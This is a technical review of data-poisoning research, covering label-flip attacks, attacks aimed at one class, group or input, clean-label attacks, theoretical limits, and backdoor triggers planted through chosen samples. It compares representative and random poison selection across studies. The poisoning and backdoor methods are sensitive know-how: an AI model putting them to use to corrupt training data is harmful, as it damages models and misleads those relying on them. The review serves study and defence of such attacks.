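- One looks for wrong labels that a new classifier can fit well but the original classifier fits badly.
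- Another treats labels as adjustable numbers, changes them gradually in the direction that raises the error, and then rounds them.
- Another prefers samples that the classifier is sure about and coordinates the flips in the two classes so that the boundary rotates.
- The last builds up groups of flips, testing their combined effect on the error as it goes.

Xiao and colleagues compared these attacks with flipping random samples, those nearest the boundary and those farthest from it. On a toy dataset with 200 training samples and a curved boundary, the best attack raised the test error from 2.5% to 21.75% with 20 flips. The random baseline had an advantage in the toy tests because they drew ten random sets and kept the most damaging one.

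The next experiments used five real datasets, with 500 training samples from each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four attacks raised the error to nearly 50%, which is no better than guessing when the classes are equally large. Flipping the same number of labels at random, or flipping those of the samples nearest to or farthest from the decision boundary, hardly raised it to 30%. However, the four attacks assumed complete knowledge of the training data and the learning algorithm. Flipping the farthest samples worked rather well against SVMs with a straight boundary, but not against those with a curved one, which can bend around a few distant errors.

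In the greedy attack by Paudice and colleagues, flipping 20 of 100 training labels multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on breast cancer data, 6.0 on handwritten ones and sevens, and 4.5 on spam, averaged over ten random splits of each dataset. But they included no random flips, so the results don't show how much of the damage came from choosing which labels to flip.

### Random errors in deep networks

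*BadLabel* notes that earlier label-flip attacks focused on linear models and two-class tasks, and extends them to deep networks with many classes. The number of classes affects how much random noise a learner can tolerate. With ten classes and 20% of labels replaced at random, the right label appears on 80% of similar samples and each of the nine wrong labels on about 2%. The right label remains the most common until 90% of the labels are wrong. If the attacker instead changes all the flipped labels in a class to the same wrong one, the limit is 50%.

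Paudice and colleagues cite a 2017 study as showing that deep networks are vulnerable to random label noise, but wrong labels had little or no effect on ResNet-18 in tests by Lu and colleagues. These findings are compatible, because a network that can memorise wrong labels can still classify most new inputs correctly when those labels are few and scattered.

### Flipping most of a cluster

The newsletter example needed many copies of one input. *Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (Tavallali, Behzadan and colleagues, 2021) uses clusters of similar samples instead. The attacker first fits a model made of cluster centres, where each centre gives nearby inputs the most common label in its cluster. The attacker then picks some clusters and, in each one, randomly selects just over half the samples and changes their labels to the cluster's rarest label. That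 label becomes the most common, so the model misclassifies the whole cluster.

In a cluster of 40 night-time photographs of cars, 21 flips would cause 40 errors. If the same 21 flips were scattered over a large dataset, correct labels would still be the majority in almost every cluster. Tavallali and colleagues prove that, if the centres stay fixed, their attack can cause at most twice as many errors as flips, the same factor of two as in Blanc's limit.

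They compared the cluster attack with random flips and with flips of samples that a trained model was unsure about. The data were handwritten digits, clothing pictures and satellite measurements, and the victims included decision trees, SVMs and nearest-neighbour models but no neural networks. For each dataset and attack, they reported the lowest error among all the victims, which is the error a defender would see after picking the best model. In their graphs, the cluster attack caused the highest error or matched the next best attack.

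The comparison has two weaknesses. Each attack used a different rule for replacing labels (the rarest label in the cluster, the model's second-ranked label or a random label), so part of the cluster attack's success may come from its labels rather than its choice of samples. The cluster attacker also learned its centres from 80% of the dataset, while the victims in one of the two main set-ups trained on only 20%. Tavallali and colleagues say the attack still raised the error significantly when the attacker and victims had equal amounts of data.

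The study recommends attacking small clusters because each takes fewer flips, but its own arithmetic doesn't support this as a general rule. If every sample in a cluster has the same label, overturning the majority in a cluster of ten takes six flips and yields about 1.7 errors per flip. A cluster of 100 takes 51 flips and yields almost two errors per flip. Small clusters are useful to an attacker who can't make enough flips to overturn a large one. The study reports no comparison of small clusters with large ones.

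### Optimised and random flips at equal budgets

*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) tests chosen flips on a linear model and a small neural network. Several parties supply the data for each training step, and one of them is malicious. This attacker sees the model's current parameters, controls a share $k$ of the samples in each step, and may flip the labels of a share $b$ of those, so its total budget per step is $kb$.

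The attacker tries to push each update of the model away from the direction that clean data would give. For every sample it controls, it calculates how far the most effective wrong label would push the update, then flips the labels of the samples with the highest scores. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi prove that, for a linear model whose training program averages all contributions, no other set of flips within the budget would push that update further from the clean direction. The proof covers one update at a time, so flips that are best at each update do not necessarily do the most damage by the end of training.

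They compared this attack with random flips at the same $k$ and $b$ on MNIST handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, averaging six runs. The optimised flips generally lowered accuracy more than random ones for the linear model and a two-layer network. The difference persisted when the training program used a median or a trimmed average, which are meant to limit the effect of extreme contributions.

The random baseline picked both the samples and their new labels at random, so the main comparison can't separate the effects of the two choices. Another experiment by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi comes closer to isolating the choice of samples, because it used only handwritten zeros and ones, so each sample had one possible wrong label. An attacker can flip 5% of the labels by controlling half the samples and flipping a tenth of those, or by controlling 5% and flipping them all, which leaves no choice of which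 to flip. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that, for the same total number of flips, controlling more samples was often more damaging than flipping a larger share of a small group. They explain that a larger pool contains more samples whose flips are especially harmful.

This is good evidence that selection can matter, but the attacker is unusually powerful. The attacker has full knowledge of the model and chooses new flips at every step, so a sample can have a wrong label at one step and the right one later. Someone who alters a stored dataset before training has to commit to a single poison set, so the advantage of choosing could be much smaller. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi also note that this advantage can shrink when the inputs differ in scale, because a few large inputs then dominate the scores.

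### How much damage random flips do

A chosen attack can look impressive if random flips barely affect the victim, so it helps to know how much damage they do to different models. Khan and Abusaqer trained three standard models on 8,000 images from each of two datasets, MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. They replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with random wrong ones and measured accuracy on 2,000 clean images. The losses, in percentage points, were:

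| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Loss at 5% | Loss at 10% | Loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
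| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Each result comes from a single run, but the difference between the models is probably too large to be noise. With 20% of the MNIST labels wrong, logistic regression lost more than nine times as much accuracy as the random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. The forest probably lost less because its trees make different mistakes, so combining their votes partly cancels out the effect of scattered wrong labels. Logistic regression has 7,850 parameters here, nearly as many as there are training images, so it can fit many of the wrong labels.

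Khan and Abusaqer did not test chosen flips or neural networks, but their results show that the ratio of chosen to random damage depends heavily on the model attacked. An attack that lowered the random forest's score by five points would do more than six times as much damage as randomly flipping 20% of the labels. For logistic regression, the same five-point drop would be smaller than the drop from random flips.

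### Flipping representative samples

A search found no experiments that flip the labels of representative samples and compare the damage with random flips. The cluster attack is the closest, but it selects whole clusters for their low cost and picks samples within them at random. The other attacks choose samples by their effect on a model.

Theory gives some reason to expect that flipping the labels of a set with good coverage would do less damage than flipping those of a random set. Good coverage spreads the wrong labels evenly, so each is likely to have correctly labelled neighbours. Random draws sometimes put several wrong labels close together, where they can outnumber the correct ones.

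The number line gives a small example of this. The attacker flips two labels in the lower class, and the victim classifies each point by a vote of its three nearest neighbours. The damage is the length of the range between −2.5 and 3 that the victim misclassifies, and it averages 2.05 units over all ten possible pairs.

| How the attacker picks two samples | Pairs | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Best coverage (k-medoids within the class) | −1 and 1; −2 and 1; −1 and 2 | 2, 1 and 1 |
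| Uniformly at random | Any of the ten | 2.05 on average |
| Centre of the class and a direct neighbour | 0 and 1; −1 and 0 | 3.5 and 3 |

Three pairs tie for the best coverage, and all of them do less damage than a random pair does on average. The most damaging pairs consist of the centre and a sample next to it, although flipping the centre alone does nothing. Both kinds of pair are representative in some sense, since the best-coverage pairs represent the whole class and the most damaging pairs lie where the class is densest.

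The result may not carry over to neural networks, which don't classify by a vote among neighbours on a number line. Researchers could test this by comparing one poison set chosen for coverage, one chosen for density and several chosen at random, all in the same feature space.

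## Errors aimed at one class, group or input

An attacker who wants errors in only one part of the data can use the entire poison budget on that part. If the budget is a share $\eta$ of the training set and the targeted part makes up a share $\gamma$ of the training set, the attacker can corrupt a share $\eta/\gamma$ of the targeted part.

An attacker who could flip 1.2% of all labels could mislabel 60% of a group that makes up 2% of the data by flipping labels only in that group. A model that gives each group its most common label would then misclassify the whole group, as in the cluster attack by Tavallali and colleagues.

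Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, prove a general version of this for any learner whose prediction for an input depends only on the training samples in the same group, and which makes as few errors on those samples as it can. Flipping more than half of a group's labels forces such a learner to get the group wrong. Their formal statement allows a budget of twice the group's expected size, far more than the argument needs. A neural network only partly fits this description because it uses the same parameters for every group, so correct labels on similar groups can outweigh the wrong ones.

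The attacker's main decision is therefore which region to corrupt: a class, a group of similar samples or the samples near one input. Many published attacks then pick samples at random within that region, so any advantage over scattered flips comes from the choice of region.

### Trucks labelled as cars

Dahme attacked a single class, trucks, in a dataset of about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at intersections in Melbourne. Some 8,100 of the recordings were of cars and only 260 were of trucks. The attacker relabelled randomly picked trucks in the training data as cars. With 48 wrong labels, the retrained networks labelled 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, averaged over three seeds, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

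The attacker relabelled 48 of the about 182 trucks in the training set, or 26% of the class. Dahme puts the budget at 0.5% of the training data, but 48 is 0.5% of all 9,600 recordings, including those held back for testing. If the training set held 70% of all recordings, as it did for trucks, the budget was about 0.7% of the training data.

It is surprising that this was enough, because correctly labelled trucks still outnumbered the relabelled ones by almost three to one. The clean network may already have been weak on trucks. A model that labelled everything a car would score 84.4% on this data, only 3.2 points below the clean network. If the clean network got every car right, it recognised about a fifth of the other vehicles.

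Dahme reports that the clean network mistook almost no trucks for cars, but does not report how many trucks it recognised. If it had recognised most of them, the attack should have lowered overall accuracy by up to 2.6 points, but Dahme observed no such drop at this budget. One explanation is that the clean network already gave most trucks some other wrong label, so the attack changed the kind of error more than the number of errors.

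The results for the larger budgets are inconclusive. Relabelling 96 trucks gave a success rate of 94.9%, and for the largest budget Dahme lists 192 relabelled trucks, ten more than the training set contained. Dahme also stamped a small patch on the poisoned sound images, as a backdoor attack would, but the success rate was 94.87% with or without the patch at test time.

Dahme didn't compare randomly picked trucks with trucks chosen by a rule, so the study shows how much damage manipulating a few samples of a rare class can do, but not whether manipulating some trucks does more damage than manipulating others.

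### Attacks on groups within the data

A class is often broader than the attacker needs. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced attacks on groups such as people of one age and ethnicity, or images that a network places close together. A filter function $F$ defines the group, with $F(x)=1$ for inputs inside it and 0 for all others. If $f$ is the clean model and $f_p$ the poisoned one, the damage to the group is

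$$\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1] - \Pr[f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1]$$

The same difference for $F(x)=0$ is the collateral damage, which the attacker wants to keep small.

The attacker in this study sees neither the victim's model nor its training data, but has other data from the same source. The attacker can define a group by matching annotated features, such as education, ethnicity and gender in census records, or by running k-means on the features of a network they have trained. They then draw samples from the group at random, give them all the same wrong label and add them to the training set.

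On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues divided the images into 100 clusters. Adding 126 mislabelled images to a training set of 25,000, about 0.5%, produced a 74% error rate on one cluster, while accuracy elsewhere stayed similar. The table gives the average damage, in percentage points, to the five worst-affected clusters.

| Mislabelled images added per image already in the cluster | Small network | Large pretrained network |
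|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.3 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 32.7 | 61.6 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 62.7 |

With one added image for each existing one, the collateral damage averaged about 1.4 points for the small network and 1.3 for the large one.

These results are for the most vulnerable clusters, which the researchers identified after running the attacks. A cluster picked in advance would probably be damaged less. Some groups were also very small. On a set of face photographs, the damage to the worst-hit annotated group was exactly 40 points at all three budgets, which suggests only a handful of test images belonged to it.

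Clusters were easier to attack than groups defined by annotations. At the largest budget, the five worst-hit groups of faces lost an average of 33.5 points if they came from clustering and 19.2 if they came from annotated age and ethnicity. For census records, the losses were 36.7 and 19.5 points. The damage also depended on the features used for clustering. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, clusters of raw pixels lost 18.7 points and clusters from the network's last layer lost 32.7. A network can presumably learn a wrong answer for one group more easily if its features already separate that group from the rest.

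That doesn't make annotated groups safe. In the census data, accuracy on Black women who had finished high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

### Which groups are most susceptible

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for properties that make a group easy to attack. They used linear support vector machines and a stronger attack, which constructs new samples instead of only mislabeling existing ones. For each group, they measured the smallest number of added samples that made the model misclassify at least half its members. They tested 2,736 groups in census data and more than 12,000 in artificial data with two features.

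The difference in loss on the clean data between a "target model" and the clean model predicted how difficult a group was to attack. A target model gets the group wrong but otherwise fits the clean data as well as possible. If the difference is small, the attacker can change the predictions for the group without working against the rest of the data. Neither the size of the group nor the clean model's accuracy on it predicted the difficulty.

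The ten-message spam filter from the start shows why. Its training set has one message for each link count from one to ten, and those with more than five links are spam. To let through spam with six and seven links, the attacker needs a cut-off at seven, which makes two errors on the clean data. Adding three seven-link messages labelled "legitimate" is enough, because the old cut-off would then make three errors. To let through spam with nine and ten links, the attacker needs a cut-off at ten. That cut-off makes five errors on the clean data, because it also lets through the messages with six, seven and eight links, so the attacker has to add six ten-link messages labelled "legitimate". The two pairs are the same size and the clean filter classifies both perfectly, but the second pair takes twice as many added samples.

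*Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an interactive companion to the study, shows the same pattern in two dimensions. Groups at the edge of a cluster are easy to attack, while those in the middle are hard because correctly labelled neighbours surround them. Attacking one central group took more than 800 added samples. In the census data, making the model misclassify half of the people who had never married took 1,490 added samples, while doing the same for divorced craft and repair workers took 281, although the clean model classified both groups perfectly.

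For models with a straight decision boundary, the most typical region of a dataset is among the hardest to attack. The difference in difficulty between regions may be smaller for neural networks, because they can misclassify the middle of a cluster while still classifying the points around it correctly, which a straight boundary can't do.

Simple descriptions of a group explained only part of the variation in how hard it was to attack. Among some groups of similar size, those with more neighbours from the other class were easier to attack. But groups that were similar on both measures could still differ a lot in difficulty.

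Larger models appear to be more vulnerable. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on census records, internet comments and photographs of celebrities, using groups defined by annotations. When they flipped two thirds of the labels in a group, the damage was 89%, 45% and 22% greater for the largest models than for the smallest on the three datasets. The difference was greatest for medium-sized groups. In a group of 314 non-toxic comments annotated "Buddhist", flipping two thirds of the labels lowered accuracy on the group by 2 points for the smallest language model and by 82 points for a larger one.

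They also found that larger groups suffered more damage, possibly because those groups received more poison. Flipping two thirds of the labels means about 209 flips in a group of 314 and about 3,700 in one of 5,541. The finding seems to contradict Rose and colleagues, but they counted how many samples an attacker needs, not how much damage results from flipping a fixed share of the labels.

The smallest groups lost only 4 points on average for comments and 9 for photographs, even at high poisoning rates. By the majority argument, the models should have failed on these groups completely. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues explain that the models didn't extend the wrong labels to the entire group. People can use an annotation such as hair colour to define a group whose members don't cluster together in the model's feature space.

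### Clean-label attacks on a single input

The narrowest attacks target a single test input. The simplest would add a copy of that input to the training set with the wrong label, but this requires control over labels. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker could sometimes succeed without that control. The attack altered a training image so slightly that people would still label it correctly, but moved it close to the target in feature space. A model trained on the altered image with its correct label then tended to give the target the same label.

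They tried this on Koh and Liang's dog and fish pictures, again retraining only the last layer of a network. Each attack added one altered image to the training set. The attacks succeeded for all 1,099 targets, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average. They warned that this success rate would not hold in general, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

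Networks were harder to attack when all their layers were retrained. When only the last layer was retrained, the altered image rotated the class boundary by 23 degrees on average. When every layer was retrained, the boundary hardly moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed in a way that moved the altered image back to its own class in feature space, away from the target. Attacks on these networks reached success rates of up to 60% with about 50 altered images per target.

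Shafahi and colleagues reported that any starting image to alter worked in the dog and fish experiment, though higher-resolution images took less computation. A sample's original position matters less when an attacker can move it almost anywhere in feature space than it does in a label flip, which leaves the sample where it is.

### Easy and hard targets

The choice of target matters much more. Xu and colleagues studied a later clean-label attack, gradient matching, which alters training images so that training on them changes the network as training on the target with the wrong label would. The attacker knew the clean data, the type of network and the training method, and altered 1% of the images. Their first test, on 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, produced the 79% average success rate mentioned earlier. The attack succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations of target and wrong label,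 but much less often for others.

To explain the difference, Xu and colleagues measured how easily clean networks learn each target. They trained $M$ networks from different starting points for $N$ epochs, checked after every epoch whether each network classified the target correctly, and calculated the share of correct answers:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of correct answers}}{M \times N}$$

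EPA stands for ergodic prediction accuracy. With 100 networks and 40 epochs, a target that the networks get right in 3,980 of 4,000 checks has an EPA of 0.995.

For each of the ten classes, the researchers attacked the 50 test images with the highest EPA, which are easily classified, and the 50 with the lowest, which are difficult. They tried all nine wrong labels for each image with eight training runs per label, making 72,000 attacks. For planes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the easy images and 93.83% on the difficult ones. An average over random targets therefore overstates how well the attack works on inputs that the model has learned reliably.

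Part of this gap may be trivial, because a low EPA can mean that clean networks usually misclassify the target anyway, sometimes with the label the attacker wants. One low-EPA target, a picture of a car, scored 0.0275. A second experiment, which retrained only the last layer, avoided this problem by using only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training. The gap was still large. One attack succeeded on 49.8% of high-EPA targets and 94.7% of low-EPA ones, and a weaker attack succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%.

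In a test on ten images of each kind, altering 0.1% of the training data gave a 70% success rate on low-EPA images, the easier targets. On high-EPA images, the harder targets, altering fifty times as much data (5%) gave a similar rate of 72.5%.

Xu and colleagues propose four predictors of vulnerability, none of which requires running an attack.

| Predictor | What it measures | What it requires |
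|---|---|---|
| EPA | How often clean networks classify the target correctly during training | Many clean training runs and the true label |
| Dominant prediction score | How often the same networks give their most frequent answer | Many clean training runs |
| Poisoning distance | The smallest single training step on the target, with the wrong label, that changes the prediction to that label | A clean model and a choice of wrong label |
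| Budget bound | A lower limit on the share of poisoned data that could make training end at the resulting parameters | A clean model, its training data and a choice of wrong label |

EPA can distinguish easy targets from hard ones even when the model's confidence at the end of training is nearly the same for both. In two sets of plane images that the clean model classified with over 99.8% confidence on average, the attack succeeded in 47% of trials on the set with an average EPA of 0.996 and in 91% on the set with an average of 0.925. Poisoning distance and the budget bound help predict which wrong label is easiest to produce. For each class, the researchers compared the wrong labels with the highest and lowest success rates, and each predictor ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten classes.

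The predictors are much better at separating extremes than at ranking ordinary inputs. For 200 randomly chosen images of planes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, though it was −0.51 for another attack. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the pattern reversed in one test, with success rates of 66% on high-EPA images and 25% on low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues blame the small number of training images per class, which makes predictions during training erratic.

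All four scores rank test inputs, not the training samples an attacker would alter. They would be useful to an attacker who can target any one of many inputs and wants the most vulnerable, or to a defender deciding which inputs to check by hand.

### The fewest wrong labels that change one prediction

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied how few labels an attacker needs to flip when the classifier has a straight boundary. They looked for the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the target the attacker's label. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given limit is NP-complete, so an efficient method that works for all datasets is unlikely to exist.

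Instead, they computed an upper and a lower limit. For the upper limit, they added many copies of the target with the wrong label, trained a classifier and counted how many of the original labels it got wrong. Flipping those labels satisfies the definition. For the lower limit, they split the data into small parts, solved each part exactly and added the results. No solution for the whole dataset can use fewer flips in any part than that part requires alone.

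In one case, relabelling two handwritten zeros as fours, out of more than a thousand training digits, made a classifier read another zero as a four. The average upper limit on the number of label flips needed was about 11 for the digits (1% of the training set) and about 3,500 for a set of loan records (roughly a third). The large figures arise partly because a straight boundary fits the data badly, and partly because the count includes every label the classifier would have got wrong without an attack. The lower limits were close to zero for most datasets, so the true minimum could be far smaller than these averages.

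Finding such a set of flips doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the victim may train a different classifier that fits the altered labels about equally well. When Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues retrained on the altered digits, the target got the attacker's label only 17% of the time, compared with more than 95% on several other datasets. They also added random flips to the chosen ones until the total was two or four times as large. On census data, this sharply reduced overall accuracy without making the intended error more likely. They didn't test the same number of random flips alone.

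### What theory says when the attacker knows the test input

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) examines how much any learner can limit this kind of attack. In its model, the attacker sees the clean training set and the test input, then replaces up to a share $\eta$ of the training samples. The error is the probability that the attacker can make the learner misclassify a randomly drawn test input. Because each input may get its own poison set, an error of 5% doesn't mean that one poisoned model fails on 5% of inputs.

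The answer depends on the VC dimension $d$, which measures how flexible the learner's rules are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the rules can give every combination of labels. The spam filter with a single cut-off has $d=1$, because no cut-off can label a message with two links "spam" and one with eight links "legitimate". Hanneke and colleagues prove that the best achievable error is proportional to $d\eta$ if one of the learner's rules is always right.

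An example with twenty rare types of email shows where the factor $d$ comes from. Suppose each type makes up 0.5% of all mail, any of them could be spam or legitimate, and the attacker can replace 0.5% of the training data. An attacker who doesn't know which message will arrive can erase the examples of one type. The learner then has to guess on that type and misclassifies about 0.25% of all mail. An attacker who knows the message can erase the examples of whichever type it belongs to. The learner then has to guess on all twenty types, which make up 10% of mail, and misclassifies about 5% of all mail, twenty times as much.

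Hanneke and colleagues show that when even the best rule makes errors, an attacker can force any deterministic learner (one that always gives the same answer for the same data) to make at least twice as many errors as that rule.

The simplest case is a fair coin. The learner sees 10,000 tosses and predicts the next one by majority. Without an attack its error rate is 50%, and no other method can do better. The number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so an attacker who knows the next toss and can alter 100 of the recorded ones can make the majority favor the wrong side about 98% of the time.

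Random sampling prevents most of this damage. If the learner picks 101 of the tosses at random and takes their majority, only about one of them will have been altered, and one toss rarely changes the majority. The error is then about 58%.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, worked out how well randomised learners can do in general. They measure the excess error, which is the error under attack minus the error of the best rule without an attack. For every class of rules with VC dimension $d$ and every budget $\eta < 1/(4d)$, they prove that some randomised learner achieves

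$$\text{excess error} \le 36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\ln\frac{e}{d\eta}$$

on any distribution of data, given at least $1/\eta$ training samples. They also prove that no learner can do much better. For each one, there is a distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of at least $\sqrt{d\eta}/36$ once the training set is large enough.

The coin example also shows where the square root comes from. A good learner must nearly always predict tails if the probability of heads is $\frac{1}{2}-\sqrt{\eta}$, and heads if it is $\frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\eta}$. The gap between these values contains about $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ steps of width $2\eta$, so the learner's chance of predicting heads must change by about $\sqrt{\eta}$ over at least one step. An attacker who alters a share $\eta$ of the tosses can move the data across that step. With $d$ separate coins, each accounts for $1/d$ of the data, so an attacker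 who knows which one matters can alter a share $d\eta$ of its tosses. The excess error then becomes about $\sqrt{d\eta}$.

The theorem describes how the error grows, but it gives no useful guarantee for real systems. With the constant 36, its upper limit on the error falls below 100% only if $d\eta$ is less than about four in a million. A network that can memorise any labels on its $n$ training samples has a VC dimension of at least $n$, so $d\eta$ is 1 or more when the attacker alters even a single sample.

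Chornomaz and colleagues also prove that the learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. Suppose poisoning raises the probability of a wrong answer from 50% to 58%. The learner can draw one random number between 0 and 1 and give the wrong answer only if the number is below that probability. An attacker who sees the number in advance gains only if it falls between 0.50 and 0.58, which happens 8% of the time, so seeing it gives the attacker no extra advantage.

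## Planting a trigger response: representative, hard and random samples compared

A backdoor is planted in a few training samples, but its trigger has to make the network give the attacker's target label on all kinds of inputs that the attacker has never seen. This is a reason to poison representative samples. If samples typical of each region of the data carry the trigger, the network's response to it should spread to the samples around them, and so to most of the data.

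Suppose the response reaches every input within 1.5 units of a poisoned sample. Poisoning E, J and L then reaches all twelve plotted points, while poisoning three random samples reaches 8.5 on average. Poisoning E, B and D, the three samples in the densest regions, reaches only eight.

Experiments on graphs, brain signals and photographs suggest that the choice of samples often matters in real networks, at least when the attacker can poison only a few. It could have hardly mattered, because all poisoned samples share the trigger and a network could learn to respond to it wherever it appears.

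### Representative nodes in graphs

In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) study networks that classify the items, or nodes, in a web of links. They argue that random selection wastes part of the budget on nearly alike nodes from the same cluster. Their largest dataset has 169,343 scientific papers and the citations between them.

The attacker first trains a small graph network on the known labels to give each node a vector that reflects both its features and its links. The attacker then runs k-means within every class except the target class and picks nodes near the cluster centres. The selection rule also penalises nodes with many links, because a wrong label on a well-connected node affects its neighbours and could noticeably lower clean accuracy. As printed, the rule adds a node's distance from the centre to its link count and takes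 the highest totals. This would select the nodes it is meant to avoid, so presumably the lowest totals are intended.

With 160 poisoned nodes in the citation data, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on average over three types of victim network. The best earlier attack, which picked its nodes at random, reached 75.0%. But the two attacks also used different triggers, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to selection. The older attack sometimes did better, succeeding 99.9% of the time against one type of network on a graph of image captions, compared with 96.9% for the new one.

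In a more controlled test, Dai and colleagues kept their own triggers but picked the nodes at random. Representative nodes gave higher success rates on both datasets they tried, and the results varied much less between runs. They published this comparison only as a chart, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly. Poisoning more nodes can make up for random selection. In the citation data, the older attack's success rate against one type of network rose from 37.4% with 80 nodes to 94.8% with 2,400.

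Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) used the same score, and the same wording about the highest totals, in *Backdoor Graph Condensation*. They attacked graphs that a service provider compresses before anyone trains on them, and succeeded more than 95% of the time in every main test. However, they gave the rival attacks the same poisoned nodes, so that comparison does not measure the effect of selection.

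### Brain signals

In *Active Poisoning*, Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) compared representative samples with several alternatives. They studied networks that learn from several people's brain recordings and then classify recordings from someone new. The attacker adds the trigger to 5% of the training recordings and changes their labels to the target. The researchers used four datasets and three networks, left out each person in turn for testing and repeated everything five times. They counted a success only if the network classified the recording correctly without the trigger, so ordinary mistakes didn't inflate the results.

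The table gives the average success rate over the four datasets, in percent.

| Rule | What it picks | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any recording outside the target class | 82.8 | 68.1 | 27.0 |
| Diverse | Recordings farthest from their nearest neighbour | 87.4 | 82.8 | 50.6 |
| Representative | The recording nearest the centre of each k-means cluster | 89.0 | 86.4 | 57.9 |
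| Low uncertainty | Recordings the model is surest about | 91.2 | 86.6 | 46.1 |
| Low model change | Recordings that would change the model least if it trained on them | 92.3 | 88.5 | 48.8 |
| Low model change and diverse | Recordings with the best combined score | 92.7 | 88.9 | 62.3 |

Representative recordings did better than random ones in all twelve combinations of dataset and network. The gain was only 1.6 percentage points where random selection already succeeded 96.6% of the time, but 58.8 points in a case where it succeeded 33.1% of the time.

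The "diverse" rule scores each recording separately by its distance from its nearest neighbour, so it favours isolated recordings and is less diverse than its name suggests.

Low-uncertainty samples lie far from the boundary between classes. Jiang and colleagues reason that a trigger that can override the model's confident predictions should also override its less certain ones. They make a similar argument for low model change, and conclude that these two rules generally beat representative selection. Both rules do so on EEGNet and DeepCNN, though low uncertainty only barely does on DeepCNN. Averaged over all three networks, however, representative selection scores slightly higher, at 77.8%, compared with 74.6% for low uncertainty and 76.5% for low model change.

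The main results include no measure of spread. Part of the other rules' advantage over random selection may also come from poisoning particular people's data, because random selection took about the same number of recordings from each person while the other rules took very different numbers. The advantage gradually vanished as the poisoned share rose towards 10%.

An attacker may not know which network the victim will train. Jiang and colleagues found that low-uncertainty and low-model-change selection still worked when the attacker used a different network from the victim's. But they compared those results with an unpoisoned model, so the test doesn't show whether these methods still outperform random selection.

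### The sample nearest each cluster centre

*Diversity Matters* applied essentially the same representative rule to photographs. The attacker uses a publicly available network to turn each image outside the target class into a feature vector, groups the vectors into one cluster for each poisoned image in the budget, and selects the image nearest each cluster's centre. The attacker needs the training set but no knowledge of the victim's model.

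The study compared the rule with random selection and five other rules, using three image datasets and two triggers. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and trigger | Images poisoned | Random | Best of the five other rules | Nearest to cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, A | 20 | 81.2 | 91.1 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10, B | 20 | 87.3 | 93.7 | 96.4 |
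| Tiny-ImageNet, A | 150 | 83.8 | 91.1 | 93.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, B | 100 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 98.2 |
| Imagenette, A | 23 | 68.3 | 87.4 | 96.1 |
| Imagenette, B | 94 | 86.3 | 92.6 | 95.0 |

The average over the six settings was 96.3%, 12.9 points higher than with random selection. Clean accuracy stayed within a point of the unpoisoned model's. Choosing the images took 21 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for a selection rule that requires training models first.

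Selection by distance depends heavily on the features, but its advantage was not limited to one feature extractor. With five different extractors, the success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 95.5% to 98.3%. The rate also stayed high across the four victim networks tested, though it fell to 89.7% for the only transformer. The choice of target class affected random selection more than the cluster rule. When the target was "frog", random selection succeeded about 45% of the time and the cluster rule about 89%.

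Control experiments on CIFAR-10 with trigger A help explain the gain. Random selection succeeded 81.2% of the time. Random images with the same mix of classes as the chosen set reached 87.4%, and one random image from each cluster reached 90.9%. Taking the image nearest each cluster's centre raised this to 98.3%. Picking a typical image within each cluster therefore added 7.4 points, about twice as much as spreading the picks over the clusters. The central images beat the random images from each cluster in all five paired runs, which would happen one time in 32 if the two selection rules were equally good.

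However, typicality and coverage are partly linked, because picking central images also improves coverage. The mean squared distance to a cluster's members is, on average, twice as large from a random member as from the cluster's centre.

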